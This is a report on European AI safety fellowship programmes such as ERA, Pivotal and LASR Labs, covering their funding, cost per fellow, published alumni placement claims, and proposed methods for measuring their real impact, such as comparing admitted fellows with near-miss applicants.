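As well as recommending each other, MATS and Astra shared references and the result of a coding test, which saved the student two hours and both referees a second form. LASR Labs used a different test, on statistics and older machine learning methods, and the student guessed many of the answers. A test that all the technical programmes accepted would save applicants time, though it would also make it even easier to apply everywhere.

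### Staying in Europe or leaving for California

None of the programmes seems to publish how many of its fellows stay in Europe and how many move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Their lists of alumni's employers don't show this either, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in both London and the Bay Area.

Some people do leave for the United States. Cath Ge-Wang planned to go from ERA to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company, which is based in San Francisco, although fellows who worked in London may have been able to stay. The gap in pay must also tempt people, especially those who would struggle to afford rent on a European stipend.

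People also move from the American programmes to Britain. Soto went from Astra to UK AISI, and former MATS fellows helped found Apollo Research, one of LISA's first tenants. MATS fellows who start in Berkeley can also spend their extensions in London. In recent cohorts, about 80% of those who applied for an extension got one.

When a fellow moves to the United States, it is a loss to any British or European institution that hoped to hire her. The move matters less to a funder that wants to reduce the risks from AI wherever the work happens. Coefficient Giving supports programmes on both sides of the Atlantic and might not mind if a fellow trained in Cambridge ends up in Berkeley, provided she does better work there than she would have done at home. To find out how often fellows move, each programme would need to ask its alumni a year or two later where they live and who they work for.

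## What the programmes cost and what is known of their results

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has reported grants totalling just over £4 million for ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs since January 2023, plus $286,500 for Pivotal's Swiss predecessor. The programmes publish satisfaction scores, lists of alumni's employers and a few placement rates. None seems to have published an estimate of how many alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship, so it is hard to tell how much the money achieved.

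### The published grants

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | January 2023 | £661,720 | The Cambridge fellowship |
| CHERI, now Pivotal | May 2023 | $286,500, in two grants | The summer fellowship |
| ERA | April 2024 | £611,738 | The summer fellowship |
| Arcadia Impact | October 2024 | £1,256,600 | An office, effective altruism groups in London, and AI safety projects including LASR Labs |
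| Pivotal | November 2024 | £686,000 | Fellowship programmes |
| LASR Labs | Not given | £230,010 | The fellowship |
| ERA | 2025 | £1,876,458 | Two fellowship programmes and a conference |

ERA has received the most funding. Two grants of similar size supported its fellowship in 2023 and 2024 (Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* and Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*). The grant in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* was three times as large, but it also covered a second fellowship programme and a conference on technical AI governance.

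Pivotal's funding has grown too. Good Ventures lists the two grants to CHERI, and its *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* (2024) lists a much larger grant, made shortly before Pivotal began running two rounds a year.

LASR Labs' income is harder to work out. The £230,010 that Open Philanthropy recommended would have covered about 21 stipends at the 2025 rate of £11,000, with nothing left for staff, food or flights. LASR Labs also benefits from the grant to its parent organisation described in Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact — EA and AI Group Support in London* (2024), but Good Ventures doesn't say how much of it is for LASR Labs.

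### What one place costs

Only ERA's 2023 round has both a grant for a particular period and a known number of fellows. Dividing the £661,720 grant by 31 fellows gives about £21,300 each, or £2,700 a week for eight weeks. Most of this presumably went on rooms, food, travel, the office and staff rather than stipends, since CERI's stipend a year earlier was £5,600 for ten weeks, about a quarter of ERA's total per fellow.

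This estimate assumes that the grant paid for the whole round and nothing else. ERA may have had other income, and Open Philanthropy changed the amount on its page in April 2025, long after the summer ended. The estimate also leaves out the income fellows gave up that summer, the hours that hundreds of unsuccessful applicants spent on the form, and the time mentors gave, perhaps for little or no pay.

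A similar calculation for Pivotal, which had 38 places in 2025, would be a guess because Good Ventures does not say how long the November 2024 grant was meant to last. ERA's 2025 grant also covers the conference, and no number of fellows is given for its 2024 grant.

### Relying on one funder

Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what organisations in the field need. If it stopped funding fellowships, the European programmes would have to look for new donors at the same time. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grant-makers worldwide work on AI safety, so the programmes would have few people to ask.

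A programme with one main funder can report its results privately, whereas a charity with many small donors has to publish its results to persuade them. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that Coefficient Giving has made several very detailed internal studies of his programme's impact and never published them. He expects that it has done the same for its other large grantees, which might include ERA and Pivotal. These studies may well be good, but outsiders cannot check them, and another donor who wanted to share the cost would have to trust Coefficient Giving's judgement.

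*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits what 17 programmes publish about their results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. Only AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In a reply to the audit, Kidd said he thought the camp had done so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. If he is right, a large grant removes one of the main incentives to publish good evidence.

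### What the programmes report about their alumni

| Programme | Date | Claim | Number of alumni behind it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | September 2025, and again in 2026 | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not given | Not given |
| Pivotal | April 2026 | 129 alumni over seven cohorts, with examples of their jobs | No placement rate | Not given |
| ERA | 2023 | About 80% still do relevant work, and 60% direct research | Probably about 30 | Personal contact and "rough googling" |
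| ERA | Current website | More than 200 fellows, with employers for 27 | No placement rate | ERA's own selection |

LASR Labs' 90% is the highest rate and the hardest to check. Riggs and Robertson (2025) used it in *LASR Labs applications open*, and LASR Labs repeated it a year later in the call for January 2027. Thomas-Walters found it only in recruitment posts. It might include people who worked in the field for six months and then left, or who went straight into another fellowship.

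ERA's 2023 figures are rough, but ERA was open about how it got them. They describe the roughly 30 fellows of 2021 and 2022, so 80% would be about 24 people and 60% about 18. ERA counted organising and community-building as relevant work, and it had low confidence that fellows would stay in the field.

Deciding what counts as relevant is difficult even for someone who knows every fellow. In late 2023 ERA published the stories of six alumni, which it said were not a representative sample. One had studied nuclear risk as a fellow and then become a data scientist at the European Commission, working on early warning of conflicts outside the EU. An evaluator could reasonably count this job as existential risk work or leave it out. Another, who had studied whether protests could slow AI down, was unsure whether he would continue in the area. With only 30 alumni, each decision about one person changes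 the result by more than three percentage points.

ERA now lists employers for 27 of its fellows, at most one in seven, and introduces them as alumni who work on risks from advanced AI. The list also isn't fully up to date. It gives Claire Dennis's employer as GovAI, but according to her profile on the same page, she has moved to Microsoft.

Pivotal Research also gives examples of its alumni's jobs rather than a placement rate. It says alumni have gone to UK AISI, GovAI and Google DeepMind, among other places, and that a handful have founded organisations such as PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact.

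Fellows rate Pivotal 8.8 out of 10 for quality, and its net promoter score is 64. This score is the percentage of respondents who put their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the percentage who put it at 6 or less. Pivotal doesn't say how many fellows answered. It warns that satisfaction scores "could be easily gamed" and are not the same as research impact. A programme could raise them without improving its research, for example by accepting people who were already enthusiastic or by providing better food.

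The best independent figures are in Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, which draws on the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine programmes, including 118 people from GovAI, 84 from ERA and 67 from Pivotal, but none from LASR Labs. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged the profiles quickly, with help from AI tools. He also found people through LinkedIn, where those who have left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship.

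Clay's counts of what fellows did next are probably more reliable. Of the ERA fellows, 17 (20%) went on to another fellowship, compared with 15% at Pivotal, 10% at GovAI and 7% at MATS. He thought it inefficient that so many people did more than one fellowship, but a commenter pointed out that changing careers may take some people six months and others three. If so, ERA is doing useful early training, though its fellows are further from a job than a high retention rate suggests.

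### Why a placement rate does not measure the effect

Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants, and people selected this strictly have a good chance of finding a job in the field even without the fellowship. A 90% placement rate may therefore reflect whom a programme selects more than what it teaches them.

In a hypothetical programme of 20 fellows, 18 enter the field, but 12 of them would have done so anyway. The placement rate is 90%, but the programme has brought only six additional people into the field. At ERA's 2023 cost of £21,300 per fellow, the programme would cost £426,000, or about £24,000 for each fellow who enters the field and £71,000 for each one who would not have entered otherwise.

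Even six may be an overestimate because, as Thomas-Walters points out, some employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If that was true of three of the six, the field has gained three researchers, at a cost of £142,000 each.

A fellowship may still help the other 12 start sooner. If each begins six months earlier, the field gains six years of work. Kidd says speeding people up is the main goal of MATS. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years will value those six years highly, but a programme that claims this benefit needs to measure how much time it saves.

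Some programmes have asked their alumni what they would have done otherwise. Respondents to the MATS survey said that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme, and that it probably brought forward the research agenda behind another organisation, Timaeus, by more than a year. Founders are in a good position to know this, but most people find it hard to imagine a career they didn't have, and they may want to be kind to a programme that paid them. Only 46% of MATS alumni answered. Thomas-Walters suspected that many were determined enough to find another way in, because 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend.

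BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* counts 123 graduates of a related programme, an introductory course, who now work more or less full-time on AI safety. Eighteen already did so when the course began. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the other 105, fewer than one in five, would not be in the field without the course, based on their earlier career plans and a later survey. This estimate is much more modest than a placement rate, but it is still a self-assessment, and a course is different from a fellowship.

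### Evidence that would do better

The programmes score their applicants and keep the results, so they already have most of what they need to form a comparison group. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing the last people to get in with those who narrowly missed a place. The two groups should be much alike, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Eighteen months after the admissions decision, she would check who works full-time on AI safety and who has published. LinkedIn and conference proceedings contain much of this information, so the study would not need a survey or disrupt a round. The programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data this way.

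The main difficulty is that cohorts are small. Suppose that, in the invented example, the programme also followed 20 near misses and found that 12 had entered the field. The estimated effect would again be six people, but with the usual margin of error it could be anywhere from one to eleven. Combining five such rounds would narrow the range to about four to eight people per round. To get that much data, several programmes would have to share theirs.

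Applicants whom ERA narrowly rejects may also get a place elsewhere. If half of them go to Pivotal or MATS, the comparison measures for them only how much better ERA is than those programmes, which is less than the effect of having any fellowship at all. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, recommends rejection letters that direct people to other opportunities and help them improve. Such help is good for applicants, but it would make a successful programme look less effective in the comparison.

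An organiser at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected for a different reason. In the organiser's experience, the three best participants often achieve more than the rest put together, and a study of people near the cutoff would miss them. This criticism seems fair. Such a study could help a funder decide how large a cohort should be by showing whether the last few places are worth paying for, but it could not show how much a programme does for its best fellows.

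Blind ratings could show whether fellows do better research than applicants who were narrowly rejected. A panel would read work by both groups from the same period, without knowing who wrote it. Kidd has suggested that an expert panel could assess fellows' final research as an early sign of impact. The panel would need several members, because one person's opinion of a beginner is unreliable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two people who turned out strongest had started "below average".

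A programme could find out how replaceable its alumni were by asking the employers who hired them whether they had another suitable candidate, and how much worse that person would have been. Thomas-Walters found that only the careers charity 80,000 Hours had come close to doing this. It counted 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Employers could also say how much time the fellowships save them by screening candidates, which is a benefit even when they would have hired the same people anyway.

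No programme in the audit, which included ERA and LASR Labs, had published a study with a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey they based their claims on. The audit did not cover Pivotal or GovAI, but neither seems to have published such a study.

ERA came closest to promising a published evaluation. It said in its theory of change that it was tracking its results against more rigorous targets and would give details in a post on its impact. When it later published the alumni stories, it said only that it was doing an in-house evaluation and "might publish it in the future". It doesn't seem to have done so. Its data from 2023 would be especially useful now, since the 50 or so people it interviewed and turned down have had three years to find other work.

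Kidd gave several reasons for not running an experiment that admits fellows by lottery. MATS's volunteer mentors choose their own fellows and want the best ones available, and its most important results take six to 18 months to appear. He also thinks AI may match people at most work within a few years, so MATS shouldn't risk a weaker cohort. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment and aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

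### More fellows than jobs?

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. ERA, Pivotal, LASR Labs and GovAI probably account for about a tenth of them. There is no good recent count of jobs in the field, but evidence from employers suggests that many fellows will struggle to find one.

Employers mainly lack senior people, who are also the ones able to supervise beginners. John Teichman of MATS, whom Żurek cites, interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this shortage makes organisations extremely selective. They look for people who can contribute without much supervision, an ability that is hard to demonstrate after nine weeks with a mentor and a research manager. Teichman also thinks recent progress in AI is moving demand further towards experienced staff. Employers also struggle to find operations and programme staff, and few fellowships apart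 from GovAI's Applied Track train them.

Placement rates may hide some of this difficulty. Fellows on a six-month extension or a second fellowship are working in AI safety but have not yet found an employer. Programmes would need to report permanent posts separately to show whether the jobs exist.

Kidd agrees that good mentors are much rarer than good fellows, but argues that the strongest candidates would skip MATS if they could get a full-time job straight away. Organisers and their supporters also point out that fellows create jobs when they found organisations, as some of Pivotal's alumni have. This helps most if the founders can raise money and find experienced staff, who are in short supply.

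80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues more broadly for training more people, on the grounds that the AI industry is growing even faster than the field trying to make it safe. It also cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, more than 60% of whom named a particular project of this kind as one of the most important influences on their career. But the survey left out people who had tried and failed to enter the field. A need for more safety researchers also doesn't mean that anyone has the money or managers to employ them.

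Żurek concludes that new programmes would still be valuable if they trained more experienced people or filled particular gaps. She also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that organisers would rather leave places empty than lower their standards. ERA, Pivotal and GovAI already take more mid-career people than they or their predecessors once did. The programmes could check from their own records whether these fellows find jobs more easily than the undergraduates of 2022 did.
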